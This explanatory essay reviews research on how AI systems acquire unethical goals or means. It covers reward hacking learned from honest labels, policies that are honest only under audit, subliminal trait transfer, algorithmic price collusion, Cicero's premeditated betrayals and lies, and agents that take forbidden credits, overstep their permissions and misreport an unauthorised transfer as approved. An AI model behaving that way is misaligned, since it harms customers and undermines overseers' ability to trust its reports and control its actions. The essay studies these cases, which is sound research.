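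In another example, an agent collected apples in a small grid world and could pick up shields against monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so it had little experience of acting without them. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields had never earned it any points. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200.

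None of these agents wronged anyone. A wrong goal leads to unethical means only when the agent can see that deceiving or harming someone would help achieve it, and Shah and colleagues had to invent an example of this. In their example, an assistant schedules Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants, so it learns to book restaurants rather than whatever Alice prefers. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID so that she will agree to lunch at a restaurant. Every booking in its training was correct, and none of the training examples involved lying.

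Shah and colleagues also describe an AI version of the two clerks. One system does the task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves identically throughout training, and correct feedback can't favour either one. The researchers acknowledge that their account doesn't predict which system training will produce. They also designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

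### Which goal an agent learns

Later experiments have tried to predict the learned goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had a shape and a colour, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then another. The researchers then put each agent in 276 new two-object environments and recorded which object it reached first.

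The agents' choices could have been erratic, since nothing in training had required them to rank unfamiliar objects. They turned out to be fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the chance that the agent prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

An object that scores 1 point higher should win about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

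Shape tended to matter more to the agents than colour, but Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in their own maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. So a developer can't use a general rule about what such agents notice to work out which goal an agent has learned.

Agents trained to seek one object and then another also kept valuing features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned much less about the second object's new features. Reversing the training order could change the result considerably. If language models behave the same way, a shop agent that learned to value sales before its developers began to reward honesty might keep valuing sales, and might learn little about honesty wherever honest conduct also led to sales. That is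 a large extrapolation from agents that see an 8-by-8 maze as coloured pixels. These agents had no human text to copy, but they also had no opportunity to do anything wrong.

Both early papers found that more varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Developers who don't know which variation matters can use a program to find levels with high regret, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that this helps. Regret is the gap between the best score possible in a level and the score the agent gets. If the coin lies to the left and the agent runs right, the best score is 10 and the agent gets 0, so the regret is 10. Training on high-regret levels therefore exposes the agent to levels where the coin is away from the right-hand wall. Choosing the levels where the agent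 scores worst works less well, because some of them don't allow a high score.

The method needs correct scores for every level it generates. A program can supply them in CoinRun, but for the shop, someone would have to decide the honest answer in each new dispute with a wholesaler. Practice cases in which the agent turns down a profitable lie would require the same kind of judgment.

### Correct rewards that make matters worse

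Barzdukas and colleagues tested the problem in language models, though they introduced the fault deliberately. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After this fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice or as Bob about equally often.

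The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on those questions but fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions with label B. The model hadn't lost any knowledge, since the questions were the same. Training had selected Alice, who refuses questions with label B. The researchers saw the same general pattern in several other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

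In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks didn't fix the underperformance on 2027 tasks. A developer who retrained each year on that year's failures would always have a model that underperformed on the next year's tasks.

They also analysed an idealised model made up of fixed policies, each with a share wᵢ of the behaviour and an average training reward rᵢ. The shares depend on underlying weights, and training changes the weight of policy i at the rate

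wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Applied to the audited clerk, this has an unpleasant consequence. The shares below are invented, but the changes follow from the formula. Training stops when the careless policy is down to 1%.

| Policy | Reward on audited claims | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest always | 1 | 20% | 17% |
| Honest only under audit | 1 | 30% | 82% |
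| Careless | 0 | 50% | 1% |

The two successful policies earn the same reward, but training reinforces the more common one more strongly, because each policy's update is multiplied by its current share. That policy gains all the share the careless policy loses, plus a little of the honest policy's share, even though every reward was correct.

If the two starting shares had been swapped, honesty would have gained just as much. The result therefore depends on the model's tendencies before this stage of training, which in a language model come mainly from pretraining. A model pretrained on many examples of decent human conduct may start with the larger share on honesty. Nobody knows what the starting shares would be for a model trained on strictly clean text.

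Real models don't consist of fixed policies, and Barzdukas and colleagues describe their construction as deliberately simple and possibly unlike natural failures. Their fine-tuning examples also contained the bad behaviour from the start. But the rewards were correct throughout, and training on them made the model useless on identical questions.

### Honest answers, more cheating

In all of these experiments, the new cases differed from the training cases. The coding experiment in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, introduced in the first section, is odder because its new problems came from the same collection as its training problems. GPT-4o-mini learned from honest solutions to problems with one wrong test, and then cheated more on the new problems.

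To produce the solutions, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing a special case for a wrong one, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. They used another language model to identify the cheats and kept only honest solutions. The final set had just 146 examples. One of the researchers checked many of them by hand and removed two or three cheats that the other model had missed. A few could have remained, but the effect also appeared in the multiple-choice variant, where the model picked between an honest program and a cheating one, so nobody had to judge which was which.

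The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. It cheated nearly as much as a copy trained only on cheating solutions with the prompt left in. A reader objected that this comparison exaggerates the effect, because that copy may mainly have learned to cheat when told to. But the model also cheated more than it had before fine-tuning, and that result doesn't depend on the comparison.

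Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, as the first section reported, but many were innocent. When a researcher drew ten at random, seven looked harmless, two suspicious and one borderline. In one of the suspicious ones, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test claimed that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 was 20. The model noticed the error and considered adding a condition to work around it, then wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning on that example teaches the model to write the function, and also to write the paragraph before it. The probability of cheating can be split in the same way:

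P(cheats) = P(considers cheating) × P(cheats, having considered it)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model considers cheating on 10% of problems before training and cheats on half of those, or 5% of the total. Training on honest solutions that talk a lot about tests leads it to consider cheating on 40% of problems, but it then cheats on only a quarter of those. It now cheats on 10% of all problems, even though it is less likely to cheat when it considers doing so.

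This would also explain the results in other models. GPT-4o cheated more after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less. In the illustration, a model that already considers cheating on 90% of problems has little room to consider it more often, so it cheats less overall when it follows through less often. All of these models still cheated more than copies trained on the same solutions with the prompt left in.

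Training on the code alone, with the reasoning deleted, would test whether the reasoning causes the rise in cheating. If it does, the rise should mostly disappear. If the rise remains, the honest code itself must contain some trace of the prompt that produced it. Several readers suggested this test, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable but hadn't run it.

The labels in this experiment were correct in the sense that every solution the model learned from was honest. The tasks were flawed, since each contained an incorrect test that the model could exploit, but the filter ensured that no exploit was rewarded. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correct labels on final answers aren't enough. It doesn't show how a model would behave if it had never been exposed to the idea of cheating, because the prompt introduced that idea.

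### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

The idea that perfect labels might still teach cheating came from Alex Turner, who mentored the project and led the work on power-seeking theorems described earlier. His 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, so the agent ends up with the habits that training strengthened. He thought people were wrong to picture an agent that wants reward and works out how to get it.

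Turner's essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If training had rewarded an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward than the pizza. Turner expects that trained agents will not be reward optimizers. In a note added in 2023, he restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from the rewards it earned. These include PPO, which developers have often used to train language models.

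Under the perfect-labels post, Turner said the result supported the view in his essay. The researchers had rewarded only good outcomes, but the reasoning that led to them included thoughts of cheating, and training strengthened those too. Other readers doubted that his essay deserved the credit. One pointed out that work on goal misgeneralisation had long described models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. A defender of the essay replied that earning high reward is different from trying to maximise it. Another reader thought the result was new for a different reason, because thinking about cheating didn't help the model earn the reward here, yet the model picked it up as a reflex.

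The most useful objection distinguishes the reasoning a model writes down before a good answer from the internal computation that caused the answer. The experiment supports the claim that training strengthens the written reasoning, which is unsurprising, since fine-tuning on a text makes that text more likely. Turner's essay depends on the claim that training strengthens the internal computation. But training pushes a model towards the easiest way of producing the same words, which could be a different computation from the one that originally produced them.

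Some critics reject the essay and hold that language models do pursue reward, citing reward hacking as proof. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's argument that Turner is wrong about a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms treat reward as a target. In *Steering RL Training*, discussed in the last section, models overwrote the tests in 14% of cases even though they had solved the puzzle and overwriting earned them nothing extra. This looks more like habit than a calculated pursuit of reward, though a model unsure of its own solution might overwrite the tests to be safe.

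If Turner is right that reward only builds habits, correct rewards don't guarantee a correct goal, which supports the fourth premise of the argument about clean data. But his view also weakens the argument, because a score that favours fraud wouldn't guarantee an agent that looks for fraud. An agent trained on that score might never think of forging a quote, however well forgery would score, unless it had stumbled on forgery in training or had learned to compare plans by their results.

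### Traits hidden in numbers

Honest code might carry a trace of a dishonest prompt through what researchers call subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
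3. Throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student's answer is often "cat". In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 such lists. One student's answer was "cat" 87% of the time, while another, trained on the same lists by a different method, gave that answer 3% of the time.

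The difference came from how much of the model the training could change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and adds a small correction to each table of numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1, its smallest setting, trains 2,000. The student at 87% was trained with rank 1, and the student at 3% with full fine-tuning.

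Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion of Nief and colleagues that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Nief and colleagues had found that it was strongest at middling ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. But when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every rank, the effect fell steadily as the rank rose. Penalties that kept changes small also strengthened it, as did more lists, provided they were new ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on training favour simple solutions, and that the simple way to imitate this teacher's numbers includes adopting its love of cats. A developer who restricts fine-tuning to keep a model close to its original behaviour could therefore make this problem worse.

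Cloud and colleagues argued that the number version works only if teacher and student start from the same base model. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak. This dependence on the base model would be expected if the lists carry a pattern that affects only a network with nearly the same internal numbers. Because of it, the perfect-labels researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Those models also cheated more than they did with standard training, so hidden traces can't be the whole explanation. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where such traces could have added to it.

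A related effect, "phantom transfer", is harder to contain. The teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers, and its bias can pass to a different base model even after a filter removes every explicit reference to it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) reports that no defence tried on the data has reliably found or removed such a bias, even when the defenders knew which bias to look for. The paper's own method compares the meaning of the answers with that of clean ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when the researchers knew which model was the teacher, and 0.46 when they didn't. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrasing.

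A list of numbers is clean by any standard a reader could apply. But in each of these experiments, somebody deliberately gave the teacher its trait, and the student copied it through patterns that no reader could detect. A love of cats is also very different from a willingness to cheat customers. Subliminal learning is therefore at least as much evidence that models copy misconduct as it is evidence for the argument about effective means. It also gives developers reason to doubt that filtered data is clean, especially when another AI wrote it.

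Tests of the finished model can also miss a preference it learned in training. Nief and colleagues passed a preference for wolves on to a student model whose instructions during training introduced it as ChatGPT. When the test used the same introduction, the student's answers mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time. When the instructions introduced it as Qwen instead, the figure was 0.9%, so a test that used only that name would have missed the preference.

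## Learners with little or no misconduct to copy: poker, pricing and Diplomacy

A student model can pick up a hidden preference only from a teacher that already has it. The second premise is that a capable AI needs no such teacher, because it can work out unethical means that nobody has shown it. Language models are a poor test of this because their training text is full of fraud and lies. Programs that learn by trial and error are a better one. Pluribus, a poker program, and the simulated sellers in a well-known pricing experiment learned without human examples. Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, did learn from human messages, but its developers tried to make it honest.

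### A bluff without a teacher

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), describe how Pluribus learned six-player Texas hold'em. They gave it the rules but no records of games played by people or other programs. It started by playing at random against copies of itself. After each practice hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much more or less each alternative would have won. It added the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and chose actions with higher regret more often. Training took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing.

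Pluribus then played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, and won about five big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that starts the hand). A video from Carnegie Mellon University shows it using a very large bluff to beat professionals.

A small example shows why bluffing makes money in poker. Ann and Ben have $100 in the pot and one round of betting left. Ann holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and Ben's hand is in between. Ann can bet $100 or show her cards without betting. If she bets, Ben can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by putting in $100. Ann always bets her unbeatable hands, so she only has to decide how often to bet the worthless ones.

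| Ann bets a worthless hand | Ben's best reply | Ann's average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Fold | $50 |
| Half the time | Fold or call | $75 |
| Always | Call | $50 |

If Ann never bluffs, Ben folds whenever she bets, and she wins $100 with half of her hands. If she always bluffs, he calls, and she wins $200 half the time and loses $100 the other half. Both strategies earn her an average of $50 a hand. If she bluffs with half of her worthless hands, two-thirds of her bets are genuine. When Ben calls, he then loses $100 twice for each time he wins $200, so he does equally well calling or folding. Ann averages $75 a hand whichever he does.

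Ann could find this rate by playing thousands of hands and doing more of whatever won money. She wouldn't need a concept of honesty, or even of what Ben believes. Facebook (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, gives the same reason for Pluribus's bluffs, saying that occasional bluffing can work but a player who always bluffs is too predictable. During a match, Pluribus calculates how it would act with every hand it might hold before playing the hand it has, so that its bets don't give away its cards.

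Pluribus didn't copy any of this from people, and its play sometimes differs from theirs. Poker players traditionally regard "donk betting", which means opening a round with a bet after ending the previous one with a call, as a mistake, but Pluribus does it far more often than professionals do.

Bluffing deceives an opponent about the cards, but it isn't wrong, because everyone at the table has agreed to a game that allows it. Pluribus also had no opportunity to cheat. It could only fold, call or choose from at most 14 bet sizes, and none of these let it see another player's cards. The researchers also prevented it from cheating by secretly working with other players. When five copies of Pluribus played one professional, the copies didn't know who their opponents were and didn't adapt to them. Pluribus therefore shows that a program can discover deception without examples, but not that it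 would break a rule to win.

### Why two shops might keep their prices high

Customers, unlike poker players, haven't agreed to a game in which sellers try to outwit them. Suppose the shop from the earlier sections and the shop next door both sell bottles of water that cost them $1. Each can charge $2.50 or $3. If both charge $3, each sells 50 bottles a day, and if both charge $2.50, each sells 52. If their prices differ, the cheaper shop sells 80 and the more expensive one sells 22. The table gives the first shop's daily profit.

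| | Neighbour charges $3 | Neighbour charges $2.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop charges $3 | $100 | $44 |
| Shop charges $2.50 | $120 | $78 |

On any single day, a seller earns more by charging $2.50, whatever the neighbour charges. So two sellers who look only one day ahead will both charge $2.50 and earn $78 each, although both would prefer to earn $100.

The two shops can do better over a longer period if each punishes the other for undercutting. Suppose that after one shop undercuts the other for a day, both charge $2.50 for two days and then return to $3. The shop that undercuts gains $20 on the first day and loses $22 on each of the next two. If a dollar tomorrow is worth 95 cents today, the two losses come to about $41, so undercutting doesn't pay. The owners don't have to communicate for this to work. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the threat of punishment distinguishes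 it from ordinary high prices.

### How simple programs learned to collude

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple pricing programs would find such a scheme by themselves. In the main experiment, two simulated sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both choose one of 15 possible prices at the same time. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the price that would maximise their joint profit is a little over 1.9. The sellers can't communicate, and they start with no information about the market.

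Both use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table of estimates of how much profit a price will lead to in the long run. The table has a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the last period (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for each of the 15 prices the seller could charge next, which makes 3,375 numbers. After each period, the program changes one of them:

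new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

In the experiment that the researchers analyse most closely, α is 0.15, so an estimate moves 15% of the way towards the latest evidence. δ, the weight on the next period's profit, is 0.95. A seller picks either the price with the highest estimate or a random one. All its choices are random at first, but only about 2% are after a million periods.

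In the shop example, this rule can teach a seller not to undercut. Earning $100 a day forever is worth $2,000 at this discount rate. Suppose the seller's table overrates undercutting at $2,020. The seller tries it and earns $120, but the neighbour responds with two days of low prices, so the seller's future earnings from the next day onwards are worth only $1,957. This attempt implies that undercutting is worth 120 + 0.95 × 1,957, or about $1,979, so the estimate in the table drops to about $2,014. After five attempts with the same result, the estimate is below $2,000 and $3 becomes the better choice, so the seller has learned to avoid a price war without any representation of what one is.

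Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit from perfect collusion:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (collusive profit − competitive profit)

For the shop, the competitive profit is $78 and the collusive profit is $100, so an average profit of $96.70 would give a Δ of 0.85. The main experiment had the same average Δ over 1,000 runs. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

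To find out what kept prices high, the researchers waited until both programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period while the other kept using the strategy it had learned. In a typical case, both programs had settled on a price of 1.78. In the period after the forced cut, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54. Both then gradually raised their prices, and in most cases the punishment was over within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

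When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price by only 0.04, both sellers dropped their prices to about 1.55 in the next period before recovering to 1.78. If prices simply tended to settle at 1.78, such a small cut would not lead to a much larger drop. The drop makes sense as a punishment, and the seller that had been forced to cut its price behaved as though it expected one.

### Objections to the pricing result

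The sellers learned slowly. With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. The researchers reply that profits start to rise long before then, and that a firm could train its program in a simulated market first. But a program trained that way could face unfamiliar competitors in the real market, so the researchers also paired trained sellers with new partners. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The new pairs then learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original time, although their profits ended up somewhat lower.

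A more serious objection is that the high prices may come from bad learning. A program that has explored too little might never learn that a price cut would raise its profit, and two such programs would keep prices high by mistake. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study with this problem, in which sellers restricted their output even when they had no memory and so could not punish each other.

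Their own sellers passed the corresponding test. Without memory, they priced almost competitively, and when the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, Δ fell to 0.16. In about half of the runs with normal settings, each seller's strategy was an exact best reply to the other's, and sellers gave up only 0.2% of their possible payoff on average. One result still fits the objection, because Δ rose slightly as δ fell below 0.35. The researchers attribute this rise to disrupted learning. Poor learning can therefore raise prices a little in this market, but it doesn't explain the punishments.

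Critics can also say, correctly, that the programs don't understand collusion, since their tables contain only estimates of future profit. The programs therefore aren't capable AIs in the sense of the first premise, because they don't compare different ways to reach a goal. But their lack of understanding is useful for the second premise, because a program that can't understand a report of a price-fixing trial can't have got the idea from one. The language-model agents that fixed prices in the simulated shops could have got the idea that way.

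It is harder to say whether the sellers did anything unethical. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements, and these programs never made one. But at $3 a bottle, each shop's 50 customers together pay $25 a day more than they would at $2.50, and they get nothing in return. By the payoff test from the first section, the high prices were also a means to profit, because they mostly disappear when the seller has no memory or cares little about the future. Most people would probably think worse of two shopkeepers who did this than of a poker player who bluffed, even if the shopkeepers broke no law.

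### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from four changes in behaviour: more price changes per day, faster reactions to competitors, and different responses to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017. Because adopters may differ from other stations in other ways, such as having better managers, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's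 stations that had adopted, on the theory that head offices help with the cost.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a shorter article with the same main title, Clark and Ershov (2023) estimate that adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15% on average. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors. If the software had merely helped stations judge demand, those with no local competitor should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, roughly as the sellers in the simulation punished each other. They did not become more likely to follow a price increase.

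Compared with a simulation, this is much better evidence that learned collusion matters outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence that software discovers collusion unaided. Clark and Ershov explain that such programs first train on past prices, sales and costs. Those prices came from a market run by people, so the software could have picked up some tacit collusion from them. Stations in the same town may also have bought the same software, which could then have coordinated their prices. The researchers know of no direct evidence that any brand or software firm acted anticompetitively.

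### An honest player of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then reveal their orders all at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. Players can't get far without allies, but only one can win, so alliances tend to end in betrayal. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception in the game, uses part of Cicero to spot suspicious proposals and describes deception as crucial to winning.

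Meta announced Cicero in 2022. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company wanted Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and that its developers said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. Their two main precautions were to train it on a "truthful" subset of their data and to train it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make.

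*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cicero chooses its moves before it writes its messages. As France, it might plan to send a fleet from the Mid-Atlantic to Portugal and an army from Burgundy to Marseilles. A language model then writes messages with these moves as part of its input. An honest message about the coming turn is therefore one that describes the planned moves correctly.

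Neither precaution makes Cicero keep its word. Cicero can truthfully tell England that it plans not to attack, then attack anyway because that looks better when orders are due. The message was honest when Cicero sent it, but England has still relied on a broken promise. Selecting truthful messages doesn't prevent this, because a model can learn from thousands of sincere promises without learning to treat a promise as a reason to do what it promised. A shop agent could likewise tell a wholesaler its real plans, then change them once he had lowered his price.

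### What Cicero did

Park and colleagues read the transcripts of Cicero's games and found many broken promises. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of a zone between them, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

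A change of plan could explain both cases, which would be consistent with Meta's claim that Cicero never backstabbed intentionally. Another case is harder to defend. Cicero, again as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero planned to break the promise before making it.

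They infer the plan from the order of the messages. Cicero's stored plan when it wrote to England would be better evidence, and Wongkamjan and colleagues could read such plans in their own games. If the plan was to defend England, Cicero was erratic. If it was to attack, the training meant to make Cicero's messages match its moves had failed.

Cicero's most famous lie was an excuse for being absent from a game. Its servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped it by making a human opponent trust it more. Imitation is a simpler explanation. A language model trained on human players' chat will give the sort of excuse that human players give, and a plan for moving fleets contains nothing about how to explain an absence. This lie supports the rival view that models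 copy misconduct from data. It also shows that a filter for truthful messages guarantees little, since an excuse that was true when a person typed it can be false when a program repeats it.

### Did lying help Cicero win?

Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game with the North Sea plot, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much Cicero's messages contributed to its success. They ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, of which three could send messages and four could not. In some games the three could write freely, in others they could only exchange information about moves, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games.

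The most useful kind of communication gained a player about 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that count towards victory, than random messages did. The margin of error ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true benefit may have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Cicero seems to have won its games through its moves rather than its messages, although the players in this comparison were copies of Cicero, which may be harder to persuade than people.

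They also ran about two dozen games between Cicero and human players, who marked the messages they thought were lies. Cicero won nearly all of these games but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the people. Part of their evidence comes from comparing players' promises with their final orders. This measure counts every broken promise as deception, even an honest change of plan, and Cicero still came out as more honest than the people.

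Meta's precautions may therefore have achieved something, even though Park and colleagues are right that they didn't make Cicero honest.

Diplomacy players expect to be lied to about troop movements, so most of Cicero's betrayals are no more unethical than a bluff, though they did break the standard Meta had set for it. The excuse about the girlfriend is more ethically doubtful, because players who accept lies about troop movements haven't obviously agreed to be misled about whether the other player is a person.

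### What a seller would have to know to refuse

Pluribus and the simulated sellers establish a modest form of the second premise. Programs with no human examples can find strategies that deceive others or leave customers worse off, as long as those strategies are rewarded and the program gets enough practice. These two programs needed the practice because neither could reason its way to a strategy, as the shop agent did when it worked out the value of a false quote from honest ones. An agent that understands customers and competitors could see the advantage of matching the neighbour's $3 without hundreds of thousands of attempts.

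That same agent might also see what is wrong with collusion. If the shop's score subtracted the $25 that customers overpay when both shops charge $3, the agent would score 75 at the high price and 78 at the low one, and collusion would no longer be worth protecting. In Calvano and colleagues' market, only the researchers could have subtracted that loss, because none of the 3,375 numbers in a seller's table refers to a customer. A language model knows what customers are and can estimate what they lose. Results from poker and simulated pricing can't show whether a model with that knowledge, but no examples of misconduct, would subtract the loss unprompted or simply use what it knows about customers to choose a more profitable price.

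## What AI agents do when told to succeed

Language models have the knowledge of customers that the simulated sellers in the last section lacked. In several 2026 studies, researchers gave language models a goal and a choice of means. All of these models had been trained on mixed data, which contains many examples of misconduct and of people condemning it. The studies can therefore show how current agents behave and which circumstances make misconduct more common, but not whether the agents would have misbehaved without human examples.

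### A cartel of vending machines

In the experiments that Soltes and Jung ran with Andon Labs, each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. Its goal was to maximise profit over a simulated year, and it had to find suppliers, negotiate with them, set prices and deal with complaints. According to the Harvard Gazette, some agents ran their business alone, while others competed with three rivals they could email.

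When customers complained about defective products, some agents refused refunds by claiming that the defects were normal variation. Three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered that another was selling below the agreed price, which it called a "declaration of war".

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs also punished undercutting, but they could not use language. The vending agents clearly took their talk of war from human writing. But fixing prices would have been profitable whether or not they had read about cartels, so the episode fits both explanations.

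Soltes says that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents chose it to maximise profit. The agents' reasoning logs support his claim, though the payoff test from the first section would be stronger evidence. The Harvard Gazette also reports a "broad pattern" of misconduct but doesn't give the frequency of each kind. The closest figure is from a similar market, where Li and colleagues classed about one email in eight as misaligned.

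### When the honest route is closed

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko directly varied how useful misconduct was. They built seven computer tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might do. In one, a team's budget is running short, and the agent has to keep the team's cloud service from slowing down. The agent can scale the service back, request an extension, or use a tool to take credits from another team, which company policy forbids without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent can disable the controls that are about to end an expensive training run, or submit a job under an account with privileges the agent hasn't been given.

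The prompts never mentioned these shortcuts. The agent found them by looking through the files and tools. A program checked afterwards whether the agent had used one, so the result didn't depend on what the agent reported.

Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, together accounting for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, and none of the other six exceeded 6.5%.

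The eight versions differed in one respect at a time, which allowed the researchers to measure what each change did.

| Change | Effect on the share of runs with a shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Honest route blocked instead of open | +15.7 points |
| Shortcut permitted instead of forbidden | +6.2 points |
| Rule vague instead of clear | +4.8 points |
| Permitted shortcut useless instead of useful | −7.6 points |

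Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect, and neither did adding language about existential stakes.

Each version had 210 runs, so a rise of 15.7 points means 33 more cases. The differences in the table and the total of 86 cases imply that agents took the shortcut between 3 and 6 times in the basic version and between 36 and 39 times when the honest route was blocked. They also imply that about a fifth of the 86 cases came from versions that permitted the shortcut, so the overall rate of 5.1% isn't a rate of rule-breaking, although the two are close.

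This bears on the third premise, that some unethical means score best. When the honest route was open, agents used it to complete the task in 95.7% of runs, so they had almost nothing to gain by breaking a rule. Blocking that route made the forbidden shortcut the best way to finish, and agents' use of it rose to around 18% of runs. The rise roughly fits the argument, but agents still declined the shortcut in more than four out of five runs and usually left the task unfinished. An agent with no motive except completing the task would have taken the shortcut far more often.

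Agents that took the shortcut usually tried the approved steps first. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 scaled the service back, found it was still 500 credits short, and took the credits from another team. It said finance would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and stopped. Some agents also lied about what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described one unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved".

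In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the researchers repeated the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, with the honest route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added either a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy or an official way to record that the task was blocked. The sample is small, but some of the misconduct seems to have happened because the agent had no acceptable way to fail.

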